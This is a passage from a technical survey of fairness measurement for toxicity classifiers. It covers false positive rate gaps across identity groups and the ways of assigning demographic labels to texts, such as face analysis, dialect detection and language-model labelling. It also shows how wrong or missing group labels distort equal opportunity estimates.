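Each result is the ratio of a group's FPR to that of the corresponding majority, which for religious groups is Christians. The table gives ten of the fifteen groups, starting with the highest ratio for the embedding-based classifier.

| Group | Prompted | Embedding-based |
|---|---|---|
| Muslim | 1.89 | 2.24 |
| Jewish | 1.48 | 1.71 |
| Transgender | 1.24 | 1.63 |
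| Hindu | 1.39 | 1.46 |
| Gay or lesbian | 0.90 | 1.13 |
| Buddhist | 0.75 | 1.08 |
| Female | 1.11 | 1.05 |
| Black | 1.06 | 0.90 |
| Bisexual | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Asian | 0.95 | 0.36 |

The prompted classifier wrongly flagged harmless comments about Muslims 89% more often than those about Christians. Several groups did better than the majority group they were compared with, including bisexual people, although the word "bisexual" had produced the worst results in the 2021 work on stereotypes. The embedding-based classifier was more accurate overall but had wider gaps for Muslims and Jews.

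Converting these ratios into an equal opportunity difference requires the underlying rates. A ratio of 1.89 could mean FPRs of 1% and 1.9%, which few users would notice, or 20% and 38%.

The researchers then tried to close the gaps by adding to the prompt a request to be as fair as possible. Some versions named religious groups or Jewish people in particular. The FPRs for Muslims and Jews stayed about 40% above the rate for Christians. This isn't very surprising, because the model judges one comment at a time and a gap exists only across many comments.

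A method from Prost and colleagues worked better. During training, it adds a penalty that grows as the scores of harmless comments about a group diverge from those of harmless comments about the majority. In an earlier test on a Google production system, the protected group's FPR was 2.82 times the majority's with a new form of this penalty, compared with 5.22 times with the older form. The 2024 study used the penalty to train the embedding-based classifier. For the prompted one, it trained a separate small model to correct the scores, which also reduced the gaps without much loss of performance.

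The penalty's main weakness is that it uses only harmless comments. A classifier could avoid it by lowering the scores of all comments about Muslims, including the abusive ones. The study measures performance over all groups together, so an increase in missed abuse against one group could easily go unnoticed.

### What practitioners preferred

Ashktorab and colleagues asked 24 machine-learning practitioners to choose a toxicity classifier for a fictional social media platform. Model A was the BERT classifier that over-flagged comments with identity words. The researchers had trained Model B to give a comment the same label when only the identity word changes, and Model C to be similarly accurate across groups. The participants chose again after each new set of results.

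| Results shown | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 21 | 1 | 2 |
| Accuracy by group | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Sentences with swapped identity words | 7 | 16 | 1 |
| Participants' own tests | 9 | 11 | 4 |

At first, most participants cared most about catching abuse. Of those who chose Model A, 81% gave its accuracy on toxic comments as the reason, and one wrote that "we would rather overpredict toxicity than underpredict". One participant who chose Model B thought it better to miss some toxic posts than to flag a harmless one.

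Participants split almost evenly after seeing the results by group. All ten who stayed with Model A pointed to how much abuse against minorities it caught. Most of those who moved to Model C worried that harmless comments mentioning minorities would be flagged. Both sides saw the same numbers and were trying to protect minorities. Ashktorab and colleagues conclude that accuracy by group was not enough to reveal Model A's problem, and they recommend also showing how far a model departs from equalized odds.

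The study is small, and its participants build models rather than moderate comments or receive abuse. It is better evidence that people's preferences depend on the results they see than that practitioners favour one type of error over the other.

### Counting both errors

Equalized odds covers both errors, so it avoids the choice between them. But Hardt and colleagues note that equal opportunity, the weaker condition, typically allows a more useful classifier. Equalized odds may also require random decisions in some cases, which would be hard to explain to someone whose comment was removed.

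Accuracy parity requires the share of correct decisions to be equal across groups. Gupta, Kovatchev and colleagues wrote a training penalty for it, based on the squared difference between two groups' errors. They tested it on 24,783 tweets, split by whether software classified the dialect as African American or Standard American English, and on Civil Comments, split by whether the target was male or female. Without a penalty, a BERT classifier's accuracy differed by 5.88 points between the dialects and 3.88 points between the genders. Their penalty reduced the difference by 0.9 points more on the tweets and 1.5 points more on Civil Comments than a penalty designed to equalize FNRs, with the same overall accuracy. They judged success by the accuracy difference, which their own penalty targets, so this result reveals little about missed abuse or wrongly flagged speech separately.

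A classifier can be equally accurate for two groups but have very different false positive rates. In the tweet data, raters had labelled 96% of the African American English tweets toxic, against 75% of the others. Suppose a classifier has a TPR of 0.90 for both dialects but an FPR of 0.60 for African American English and 0.18 for Standard American English. Its accuracy is 88% for both, because only 4% of the African American English tweets are labelled harmless, so wrongly flagging them barely lowers accuracy.

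*Fairly Accurate* applies accuracy parity to a different task, detecting which groups a post is about. Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease argue that the two errors are equally harmful in this task, since mistaking a post about Latinx people for one about Black people is as bad as the reverse. Across seven racial groups, the largest gap in balanced accuracy was 21.9 points with ordinary training, 11.4 with a penalty on FNR differences and 5.5 with their own penalty. Balanced accuracy rose from 65% to 79% for Native Americans and fell from 87% to 84% for Black people, the group with the most data.

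They also present a proof that accuracy parity and equalized odds are compatible only if base rates are equal or the model guesses at random. That is too strong, because a perfect classifier satisfies both at any base rates. If two groups have the same TPR and FPR, the difference in their accuracy is

(difference in base rates) × (TPR + FPR − 1)

When two groups have the same TPR and FPR but different base rates of toxic text, the classifier's accuracy is the same for both only if it is equally accurate on toxic and harmless texts. Most toxicity classifiers are not, so equal error rates usually conflict with equal accuracy in practice. For example, with a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.05 in both groups, and base rates of 50% and 10%, accuracy is 87.5% for the first group and 93.5% for the second.

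Any single number that combines the errors can mislead. The table applies several to the two invented classifiers.

| Measure | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| TPR gap | 0 | 0.10 |
| FPR gap | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Larger of the two gaps | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Sum of the two gaps | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Accuracy gap | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Balanced accuracy gap | 0.05 | 0 |

The second classifier looks perfectly fair by balanced accuracy, because group D's extra false positives cancel out the extra abuse caught. By the sum of the gaps, it looks twice as unfair as the first, although it makes fewer mistakes. The larger of the two gaps is the same for both classifiers.

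Publishing the two rates for each group avoids these problems. *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (2026) describes balanced accuracy as a fairness-oriented measure, but also lists the TPR and the share of harmless statements not flagged for each of six target groups. Readers can therefore see that the prompting methods tested caught only 42% to 59% of hateful statements, against an average of 75% for the paper's own system.

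## Whose group it is and how texts get demographic labels

Unlike a loan applicant, a comment has no race, gender or age of its own, so its group label can describe its author, any people it mentions or any people it attacks. The evaluator's choice among these changes what the DEO measures.

### Author, mention and target

Suppose a gay man posts the comment "My Muslim doctor agrees that women are too stupid to vote." It mentions Muslims and women, but it attacks only women.

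| Group label | Groups in the example | What the DEO compares |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Gay men | How often the classifier catches toxic comments written by each group |
| Mention | Muslims, women | How often it catches toxic comments that refer to each group |
| Target | Women | How often it catches abuse aimed at each group |

With target labels, the group with the lower TPR is worse off. With author labels, the group with the higher TPR has more reason to complain, because the classifier catches a larger share of the toxic comments its members write. Mention labels don't show who is harmed. If a classifier misses toxic comments that mention Muslims, the victims may be Muslims, or they may be women, as in the example.

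The false positive rate (FPR) suits author labels but not target labels, because it is calculated on harmless comments, which have an author but no target. To calculate an FPR for each target group, researchers have to broaden the definition of "target" to include people a comment is merely about.

Researchers can be certain which group a text targets only when they write the text themselves. Wang and Song inserted each group's name in turn into the same sentence, so the missed hate against women in their test definitely shows a gap by target group. For real comments, a person or an automated method has to supply the label.

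### Asking people what a comment mentions

Borkan and colleagues had crowdworkers rate the toxicity of all 1.8 million texts in Civil Comments and mark the identities mentioned in about 450,000 of them. Raters answered questions such as "What genders are referenced in the comment?" by ticking every answer that applied on a fixed list. The questions covered gender, sexual orientation, religion, race or ethnicity, and disability.

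The table gives the results for five identities. The last column is the product of the two before it and matters most for the DEO, which is calculated from only toxic comments.

| Identity mentioned | Comments | Share toxic | Toxic comments (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 53,429 | 13.7% | 7,300 |
| Male | 44,484 | 15.0% | 6,700 |
| Homosexual | 10,997 | 28.4% | 3,100 |
| Transgender | 2,499 | 21.3% | 530 |
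| Heterosexual | 1,291 | 22.8% | 290 |

The raw identity label is the share of raters who marked a comment as mentioning a group, so an evaluator needs a cut-off to turn it into a yes or no. Borkan and colleagues describe the questions and the list of answers but give no cut-off. A comment that 4 out of 10 raters marked as mentioning Muslims would fall outside the group at a cut-off of 0.5, the obvious choice, but inside it at 0.3. Lowering the cut-off probably adds mostly comments that refer to the group indirectly. If a classifier is worse at spotting abuse in such comments, the group's TPR falls although the classifier hasn't changed. Anyone who reports a DEO on Civil Comments should therefore report the cut-off too.

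Borkan and colleagues used models built from earlier rounds of labelling to pick some of the 450,000 comments, so that raters would often see identities mentioned. The comments are therefore also not a random quarter of the collection, and the group sizes in the table are a poor guide to how often people discuss each group.

Dixon and colleagues used a keyword list, which is much cheaper than using human raters but matches irrelevant phrases like "black coffee" and misses relevant ones like "same-sex marriage", which the raters could recognise.

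Demographic labeling works worst when a text never names the group. In *ParsHate*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) had three native speakers label 10,000 Persian tweets. Of the hateful tweets, 35% did not name their target directly. Most of the hate in this collection is political, so the share may well differ for race or religion.

### Recording the target

Raters of the Berkeley hate-speech data marked the groups that each text is "directed at or about". Gupta and colleagues print some examples in their work on target detection. In one harmless post, an ethnically Chinese Singaporean writes about having dark skin and about interracial friendships, and the post is labeled "Asian". Another harmless post, which says that women and non-white people face disadvantages in hiring, has all seven racial labels except "white".

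For harmless posts like these, the Berkeley "target" label marks a group that is only mentioned. This makes it possible to calculate an FPR for each group, but that FPR is based on posts that discuss the group, while the TPR is based mostly on posts that attack it.

*Rating the Raters* (2026) reports that the collection has 50,070 comments and 11,143 annotators, while Gupta and colleagues count 135,556 posts. The larger number probably includes every rating of a comment as a separate post. An evaluator who counted this way when calculating a TPR would give more weight to the comments with the most ratings.

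*Rating the Raters* also applies a strict rule for target labels, limiting its subset to comments with at least four raters, 75% of whom agree on a single target. When comments were grouped by target, every language model it tested rated comments about Muslims as hateful more readily than the model's general strictness would predict. The rule makes the labels more reliable, but it removes comments with several targets and comments whose target is hard to identify, and a classifier may well do worse on those.

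### Guessing the author from a photo

Twitter profiles rarely state the user's race or age. Huang and colleagues took tweets in five languages that other researchers had labelled for hate speech and collected the profiles of the users who posted them. They ran the profile photos through Face++, a commercial face-analysis service that estimates age, race and gender, and took each user's country from the profile's location. They reduced each trait to two groups, such as white and non-white, or older and younger than the median.

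They deliberately ignored the wording of the tweets when assigning authors to groups. Otherwise, the same words could influence both the group label and the classifier's decision, and that overlap might account for part of any gap between groups.

To check the Face++ labels, Huang and colleagues asked crowdworkers to judge the photos of 50 users in each language. Face++ agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers 94.4% of the time on gender, 88.4% on race and 82.8% on age. Because the crowdworkers judged the same photos as Face++, these figures measure agreement with other people's impressions, not with how the users describe themselves.

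Accuracy also varies widely between languages, which the averages don't show. On race, Face++ scored 96% for the Italian users, but the corpus classes 98% of its Italian authors as white, so a program that always answered "white" would probably have done about as well. For the Portuguese users, about half of whom are white, Face++ scored 78%. Roughly one author in five was therefore put in the wrong group, which is easily enough to distort a gap between groups.

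When demographic labels describe authors, the number of authors matters as well as the number of texts. The Polish part of the corpus has 10,919 tweets but only 86 authors, so a few prolific authors could determine the TPR of a whole group.

### Guessing the author from dialect

A dialect detector needs only the text. In *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) built one for African-American English from 59.2 million geotagged tweets. They matched each tweet to a census area, typically with 600 to 3,000 residents, and averaged the areas' racial make-up across each user's tweets.

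They then fitted a statistical model with four vocabularies, one each for the black, white, Hispanic and Asian shares of the population. The model treats every tweet as a mixture of the four, starting with a guess based on the user's neighbourhoods and adjusting it according to the words in the tweet. If a tweet from a mostly black area has no words typical of such areas, the model can still assign most of it to another vocabulary.

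Blodgett and colleagues checked the result against 31 spellings that linguists associate with African-American English. All but one were at least as likely in the African-American vocabulary as in the others, and 13 were at least 100 times as likely. The Asian vocabulary failed because it filled up with foreign-language words, and its use correlated at only 0.29 with the Asian share of users' neighbourhoods, against 0.83 to 0.87 for the other three. Blodgett and colleagues therefore released collections only for the African-American and white vocabularies.

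Even a perfect detector would identify how a person writes, not their race. Many African Americans don't write in this dialect, and some people who do are not African American. Blodgett and colleagues call their neighbourhood figures a "rough proxy" for the author's demographics. Researchers sometimes overlook what the detector measures. Gupta and colleagues, for example, cite it as early work on detecting a text's target, although it estimates something about the author.

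### Classifiers tested on tweets grouped by dialect

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, used this detector to look for racial bias. They trained a simple classifier, based on words and short phrases, on each of five Twitter collections labelled for abuse. They then applied the classifiers to tweets by users whose language was at least 80% African-American or at least 80% white according to the detector. There were 1.1 million "black-aligned" and 14.5 million "white-aligned" tweets, from which they drew 1,000 random samples of 1,000 tweets each.

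The table shows the average share of tweets that the classifiers put in each abusive class, for four of the five collections.

| Training data | Class | Black-aligned | White-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,849 tweets | Racism | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 16,849 tweets | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| 24,783 tweets | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 24,783 tweets | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| 20,360 tweets | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% |
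| 91,951 tweets | Hateful | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| 91,951 tweets | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% |

Across all five collections, 10 of the 11 differences were statistically significant, and the black-aligned tweets had the higher share in 9 of those 10.

Some words that the classifiers associate with abuse are more common in black-aligned tweets, so Davidson and colleagues repeated the test on tweets that all contained the same word. Among tweets containing the reclaimed form of a racial slur, the classifier trained on 24,783 tweets labeled 57.8% of the black-aligned tweets and 64.5% of the white-aligned ones as hate speech. It labeled another 41.8% of the black-aligned tweets and 34.7% of the white-aligned ones as offensive. Together, the two classes cover more than 99% of the tweets in each group, so a classifier that combined them into a single flag would have shown almost no gap.

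Nobody had labelled the black-aligned and white-aligned tweets for toxicity, so Davidson and colleagues could compare only the share of tweets flagged in each group, which is a test of demographic parity. This comparison can't show how many of the flags were correct, and very different error rates can produce the same shares. The table gives two hypothetical scenarios that would both produce the 17.3% and 6.5% for offensive tweets.

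| Explanation | Group | Truly offensive | TPR | FPR | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different base rates | Black-aligned | 16.4% | 0.80 | 0.05 | 17.3% |
| Different base rates | White-aligned | 2% | 0.80 | 0.05 | 6.5% |
| Different false positives | Black-aligned | 2% | 0.80 | 0.16 | 17.3% |
| Different false positives | White-aligned | 2% | 0.80 | 0.05 | 6.5% |

The DEO is zero under both explanations, but under the one where false positive rates differ, the classifier flags harmless black-aligned tweets three times as often. The share of tweets flagged is even less informative about the TPR. If 2% of tweets are offensive, halving the TPR from 0.80 to 0.40 lowers the share flagged by less than one percentage point.

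I think we can still say which explanation is more likely.

Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive, depending on the type of abuse. This fits better with a difference in false positives than with a difference in base rates, because a base rate of 16.4% would be far above that range. They also expected white-aligned tweets to contain more racism. But they accept that different base rates could explain part of their results, and that finding out would require checked labels for both abuse and race.

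Data labeled for both toxicity and African-American English were hard to find, and *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) reports no known dataset of this kind. *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling* (2020) instead applies a dialect detector to tweets that already had abuse labels. This is enough to calculate a true positive rate (TPR) for each dialect, but raters' bias against African-American English affects the result.

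Labelling race by photo and by dialect can also lead to opposite conclusions. The reclaimed slur appears in about 2.25% of black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones, but in Huang and colleagues' English data, where race comes from photos, the same word is a sign of a white author. The labelling method may not be the only cause, because the two studies used different tweets, and some of Huang and colleagues' came from collections that researchers built by searching for abusive terms. However, Davidson and colleagues warn that the dialect detector may exaggerate racial differences because it relies on how often each group uses particular words.

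### Texts with several groups, and texts with none

A comment can attack Black women, or Muslims and Jews together, and an evaluator has to decide which group or groups to count it under. Suppose a test set has 100 toxic comments about groups E and F. Sixty mention only E, and the classifier flags 48 of them. Twenty mention only F, and it flags 14. The other 20 mention both, and it flags 19, perhaps because two identity words raise the score more than one does. Of these 20, 15 mention E first, and the classifier flags 14 of them. The other 5 mention F first, and it flags them all.

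| Rule for comments naming both | TPR of E | TPR of F | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 48/60 = 0.80 | 14/20 = 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Count them under the first group named | 62/75 = 0.83 | 19/25 = 0.76 | 0.07 |
| Count them under both groups | 67/80 = 0.84 | 33/40 = 0.83 | 0.01 |

Counting the shared comments under both groups almost eliminates the gap, because half of F's comments then also count toward E. It also turns 100 comments into 120 entries. An evaluator could instead treat "E and F" as a third group with a TPR of 0.95, which would make the largest gap 0.25. Leaving out the shared comments gives the cleanest comparison between E and F, but it ignores people who belong to both.

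Groups often overlap in the Berkeley data, partly because a single phrase such as "non-white" covers six racial groups. In the version that Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues used, however, the counts for the seven gender groups and eight racial groups add up to 6,898, exactly the number of texts, so each text appears to count only once. If so, a text attacking Black women is either listed under just one of "women" and "Black" or missing from the data.

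Most comments name no group. An evaluator can drop them, treat them as a group of their own or include them in the background set. An evaluator using Civil Comments should separate the comments in which raters found no identity from the 1.35 million that nobody checked for identities. Some of the unchecked comments are certainly about women or Muslims, and putting them all under "no group named" would mix those groups into the comparison.

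Every comment has an author, so author labels avoid this problem in principle. But many authors have no photo or location, and a dialect detector leaves out everyone whose writing is too mixed to pass the 80% threshold.

### Language models as group labellers

Language models can read a text and name the groups in it, so they are an obvious replacement for both crowdworkers and keyword lists. *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse* (Barbarestani, Maks and Vossen, 2025) compared experts, crowdworkers and a version of GPT-3 on whether Reddit comments targeted anyone. Agreement with the experts' joint verdict, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.40 for the model and 0.58 for the crowd's majority vote. GPT-3 is long out of date, so the human figures are now more useful. When two experts agreed that a comment targeted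 someone, their agreement on the type of target was 0.92 for age and 0.73 for race, but only 0.57 for gender.

Bokaei and colleagues tested a much newer model, GPT-5, on the hateful tweets in their Persian collection and compared it with LLaMA-3, which they had fine-tuned for the task. The models had to choose from seven categories of target and could name more than one. In the table, precision is the share of a model's labels that were correct, and recall is the share of the correct labels that the model found.

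| Target | GPT-5 precision | GPT-5 recall | LLaMA-3 precision | LLaMA-3 recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 96.3% | 32.7% | 84.6% | 96.2% |
| Religion | 14.5% | 81.2% | 65.1% | 32.7% |
| Gender | 22.4% | 80.3% | 18.2% | 13.1% |
| Nationality | 7.3% | 60.7% | 43.4% | 8.2% |
| Ethnicity | 4.7% | 60.1% | 15.3% | 2.6% |

GPT-5 named too many groups. Fewer than one in 20 of the tweets it labelled as attacks on an ethnic group were such attacks, so a TPR calculated from those labels would mostly measure detection of abuse aimed at other targets. LLaMA-3 named too few and put nearly everything under politics, which accounts for 76% of the hate in the collection. Neither model's labels would be good enough to calculate a DEO between ethnic or national groups.

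These results come from one language and a very lopsided set of targets, and newer models may do better. The task is also difficult for people. The three native speakers reached an agreement of 0.60 on the target category, on a similar scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

One of the errors shows how easily a model can mistake a mention of a group for the target. A tweet mourned Mahsa Amini, whose case became a focus of political protest in Iran in 2022, and cursed the people responsible with the words "what did you do to this girl". The annotators recorded the Iranian state as the target, but the fine-tuned model labeled the target as gender because of the words "this girl".

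A benchmark can also make the task look easier by leaving out rare groups. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), which studies language models as annotators, includes a task of identifying the targets of implicitly hateful tweets. It keeps only the 26 most common targets, which reduces the data from 6,358 tweets to 5,475. The dropped tweets are about the groups with the fewest examples, where a wrong label distorts the true positive rate most.

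## Wrong or missing demographic labels

An evaluator can calculate an equal opportunity difference from partly wrong group labels, and the result won't show that the labels are wrong. Label errors unrelated to the classifier's decisions make the gap look smaller than it is, while errors related to those decisions can make it look too large, too small or reversed.

### How random errors shrink the gap

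Only toxic comments count towards the TPR, so only their group labels matter. Let p(A) be the share of toxic comments labelled A that really belong to group A, and p(B) the same share for B. Assume for now that, within each true group, the classifier is just as likely to flag a comment with a wrong group label as one with a correct label. The comments labelled A are then a mixture of the two groups, and so is their TPR:

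Observed TPR(A) = p(A) × TPR(A) + (1 − p(A)) × TPR(B)

Observed TPR(B) = p(B) × TPR(B) + (1 − p(B)) × TPR(A)

Subtracting one from the other gives

Observed gap = (p(A) + p(B) − 1) × true gap

Suppose 95% of the comments labelled A and 80% of those labelled B have the right label, and the true TPRs are 0.80 and 0.70. The observed TPRs are 0.795 and 0.72, so the true gap of 0.10 appears as 0.075. An evaluator who knew both percentages could recover the true gap by dividing 0.075 by 0.75 (0.95 + 0.80 − 1).

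The accuracy of a labelling method is usually reported instead as the share of each true group that it labels correctly. *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information* (Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues, 2021) derives a formula for the shrinkage from these rates and the relative size of the groups. The table applies this formula to a method that labels 95% of each group correctly.

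| B's share of toxic comments | Comments labelled B that belong to B | Factor | A true gap of 0.10 appears as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 0.90 | 0.090 |
| 10% | 68% | 0.67 | 0.067 |
| 1% | 16% | 0.16 | 0.016 |

In the middle row, 100 of the 1,000 toxic comments are about B, and 95 of those are labelled correctly. But 45 of the 900 comments about A are also labelled as B. The same 5% error rate therefore distorts a small group's measured TPR far more than a large group's, and a labelling method that seems very accurate can hide most of the gap for a group that makes up 1% of the data.

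Higher rates of labeling error matter even when the groups are equal in size. For example, Face++ and the crowdworkers disagreed about the race of 22% of Huang and colleagues' Portuguese users. If every disagreement were a labeling error, and the errors were spread evenly over two groups of equal size, a true gap of 0.10 would appear as 0.056.

Awasthi and colleagues also prove that, for two groups of equal size and a fixed total number of labelling errors, the gap shrinks least if all the errors fall on one group. This makes little difference when few labels are wrong. If 10% are wrong, the measured gap is 0.80 of the true gap with evenly spread errors and 0.83 with all of them in one group. If 40% are wrong, the figures are 0.20 and 0.56, but few evaluators would want to use such labels.

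As long as the assumption holds, the true gap is at least as large as the gap measured with poor group labels, apart from sampling error. Under the same conditions, a measured gap of 0.08 means a true gap of at least 0.08.

### When label errors and decisions depend on the same words

The assumption is plausible if the labels come from information that the classifier doesn't use, such as a profile photo. It is much less plausible if they come from a keyword list, because toxicity classifiers also use those words.

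Suppose a test set has 400 toxic comments about group A, of which the classifier flags 320, and 100 about group B, of which it flags 70. The true TPRs are 0.80 and 0.70, so the gap (B minus A) is −0.10. The evaluator doesn't know the true groups, so they label a comment as B if it contains a name from a list of names for group B, and as A otherwise. Sixty of the 100 comments about B contain a listed name. The other 40 refer to B indirectly, so the evaluator labels them as A. A list this incomplete is plausible because hateful comments often don't name their target, as in Bokaei and colleagues' Persian tweets.

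The table shows four classifiers, each of which flags 70 of the comments about B.

| Effect of the names on the score | Flagged, with a name | Flagged, without | Observed TPR of B | Observed TPR of A | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 of 60 | 28 of 40 | 0.70 | 0.79 | −0.09 |
| Lower it | 36 of 60 | 34 of 40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| Raise it somewhat | 47 of 60 | 23 of 40 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.00 |
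| Raise it a lot | 54 of 60 | 16 of 40 | 0.90 | 0.76 | +0.14 |

The observed gap doubles, vanishes or reverses, even though the true gap and the keyword list are the same in every row. The change comes from how the classifier treats the comments that the list misses. Knowing the list's accuracy doesn't help, because that is also the same in every row.

The reversed gap is the most worrying case, because many toxicity classifiers treat identity words as a sign of toxicity. An evaluator using keywords would conclude that such a classifier protects group B especially well, when it misses 30% of the abuse against B and only 20% against A. The doubled gap could occur with a classifier trained to be lenient towards comments containing identity words.

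Awasthi and colleagues found a similar problem in income data. They trained a model to predict whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, then compared its TPRs for men and women using seven methods of guessing gender. Each method was correct for 83% to 84% of people. The true gap was 0.115, but the estimates ranged from 0.103 to 0.205, and six of the seven were too large. The least accurate method came closest, with 0.120. Random errors would have made every estimate too small, so these errors must have been related to the model's predictions.

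Even the most accurate possible predictor of group membership can give a completely misleading estimate of the equal opportunity difference. In a case constructed to prove this, the true difference is zero, but the estimate is 1.

### Using probabilities instead of fixed labels

American lenders have faced this problem for years, because regulators check them for racial discrimination but most loan applications don't record race. A common solution is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines an applicant's surname and address with census data to estimate the probability that they belong to each racial group. A US regulator used the method in a case against the car lender Ally Bank, which settled for $98 million. Critics pointed to evidence that the method exaggerates racial gaps.

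*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explains how this can happen. It studies the gap in approval rates, which corresponds to demographic parity rather than equal opportunity, and compares two ways of using the probabilities. The thresholded estimator assigns people to a group if their probability of belonging to it is high enough, and drops everyone else. The weighted estimator counts each person partly in both groups, so someone with a 70% probability of belonging to a group counts as 0.7 of a member.

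In the paper's examples, 100 people live in a rich neighbourhood where 70% belong to an advantaged group, and 100 live in a poor one where 70% belong to a disadvantaged group. The thresholded estimator therefore assigns everyone to their neighbourhood's majority group.

| Lending policy | True gap | Thresholded | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
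| Favour the disadvantaged group by 10 points in each neighbourhood, but approve more people in the rich one | 10 points | 46 points | 18 points |

The weighted estimator is exactly right under the first policy because race makes no difference within a neighbourhood. Chen and colleagues prove that the estimator requires the decision to be unrelated to the group among people with the same proxy values.

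They then tested both estimators on about 17 million mortgage applications that record race, using only the applicant's neighbourhood as a proxy for it. The thresholded estimator overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, and the weighted estimator understated them. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 made the overstatement worse and increased the share of applicants without a label from 6.5% to 63%. The lower threshold did better only because two opposite errors partly cancelled out, so it isn't generally safer.

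The same approach extends to equal opportunity. The weighted TPR of a group is the sum of the group probabilities over the flagged toxic comments, divided by their sum over all toxic comments. It is correct if the probabilities are right on average both among the flagged toxic comments and among the missed ones, which is a hard condition to meet. In the keyword example, a comment with one of the names has a probability of 1 of being about B, and any other comment has a probability of 40/440, or about 0.09. For the classifier with the reversed gap, the weighted TPRs are 0.85 for B and 0.76 for A. The gap shrinks from 0.14 to 0.08 but still has the wrong sign.

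### The range of gaps that the data allow

Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, calculate every gap consistent with the data instead of a single estimate. They assume that the evaluator has two datasets from the same population, one with the decisions, the true labels and the proxy, and the other with the proxy and the group. They also assume that the evaluator cannot match the people or texts in one dataset with those in the other.

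When group labels are missing and a proxy is used to infer them, the true positive rate (TPR) gap provably can't be determined, however large the datasets, unless the proxy perfectly predicts either the group or both the decisions and true labels. Different gaps fit the data equally well, so any single estimate depends on an assumption that the data can't confirm.

The keyword example shows where the range comes from. Suppose the evaluator of the classifier with the reversed gap knows that 40 of the 440 toxic comments without a name are about B, but not which 40. The classifier flags 336 of the 440 and misses 104. If it misses all 40 comments about B, the TPR is 0.54 for B and 0.84 for A. If it flags all 40, the TPR is 0.94 for B and 0.74 for A. The gap, B's TPR minus A's, could therefore be anything from −0.30 to +0.20. That range includes the true value of −0.10, but the evaluator can't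 tell from it which group is worse off.

Kallus and colleagues give a formula for two groups. Among comments with a given proxy value, let q be the share that belongs to the group and t the share that is both toxic and flagged. The group's share of those flagged toxic comments lies between

max(0, 1 − (1 − q)/t) and min(1, q/t)

A similar pair of limits applies to the missed toxic comments, and combining them gives the lowest and highest possible TPR for each group.

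This works badly for toxicity because toxic comments are rare. If 10% of comments are toxic and the classifier catches 80% of those, t is 0.08. Even a proxy that gives one group an 80% probability then has limits of 0 and 1, because the other group's 20% of comments could include every toxic one. If all proxy values were like this, the gap could be anything from −1 to +1. Evaluators can fix this by collecting group labels from toxic comments only, as the evaluator in the keyword example effectively did.

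Kallus and colleagues tested the method on two real datasets. For mortgages, with county, income or both as proxies, every range for the gap in approval rates was wide and included zero. The other dataset covered 4,891 patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, for whom an algorithm recommended a high or low dose. For this dataset they calculated a range for the TPR gap, with high doses as the positive class. With genetic data as the proxy, the whole range was below zero for Asian patients, so the algorithm was definitely worse at recognising when they needed a high dose. Genes were unusually informative because they predict both ancestry and the right dose, and keywords and dialect detectors are unlikely to be as informative.

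Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) extend this approach in *Beyond Internal Data*. They combine a company's data with public data such as a census, and allow for some mismatch between the two populations. They then generate thousands of complete datasets that would fit both sources and calculate the fairness measure for each. In 25,000 simulated cases, the range of results always contained the true value.

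They also recommend using the average of all the possible values as an estimate, which is harder to accept. Its mean error for the gap in approval rates was only −0.2 percentage points, but the errors had a spread of about 15 points, so the mean was small mostly because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. That cancellation doesn't help an evaluator who has only one classifier to check. The experiments also used only three yes-or-no variables and did not cover equal opportunity.

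*Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) applies proxies to a different kind of fairness, which requires a model's scores to be right on average within each group. It also describes earlier work by Bharti, Yi and Sulam that is more directly useful here. They give an upper limit on the true equalized odds gaps, and an evaluator can calculate this limit from the proxy's error rate and the model's results in the proxy groups. If this limit is low, the evaluator can rule out a large gap without knowing the exact gap.

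### Checking some of the labels by hand

Awasthi and colleagues argue that evaluators can usually obtain at least a few correct group labels, and that a small number can improve the estimate considerably. They tested this on 2,883 English and German footballers from a video game. One model used a player's age and overall rating to predict whether he earned more than the median wage, and another used his name to predict his nationality, with an error rate of 25%. The assumption behind the shrinkage formula was reasonable here, because a player's name should be unrelated to his age or rating once his nationality and wage are known.

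The true TPR gap averaged 0.14. The table gives the average error of three ways to estimate it.

| Method | Players with known nationality | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Guessed nationalities, uncorrected | 0 | 0.083 |
| Known nationalities only | 100 | 0.084 |
| Guessed nationalities, corrected for shrinkage | 100 | 0.054 |
| Guessed nationalities, corrected for shrinkage | 250 | 0.046 |

The correction worked because it used the 100 known nationalities only to estimate how often the guesses were wrong, and estimated the gap from a much larger set of players. In the income data, where the assumption fails, the correction increased the error, and the uncorrected estimate was the most accurate of the three.

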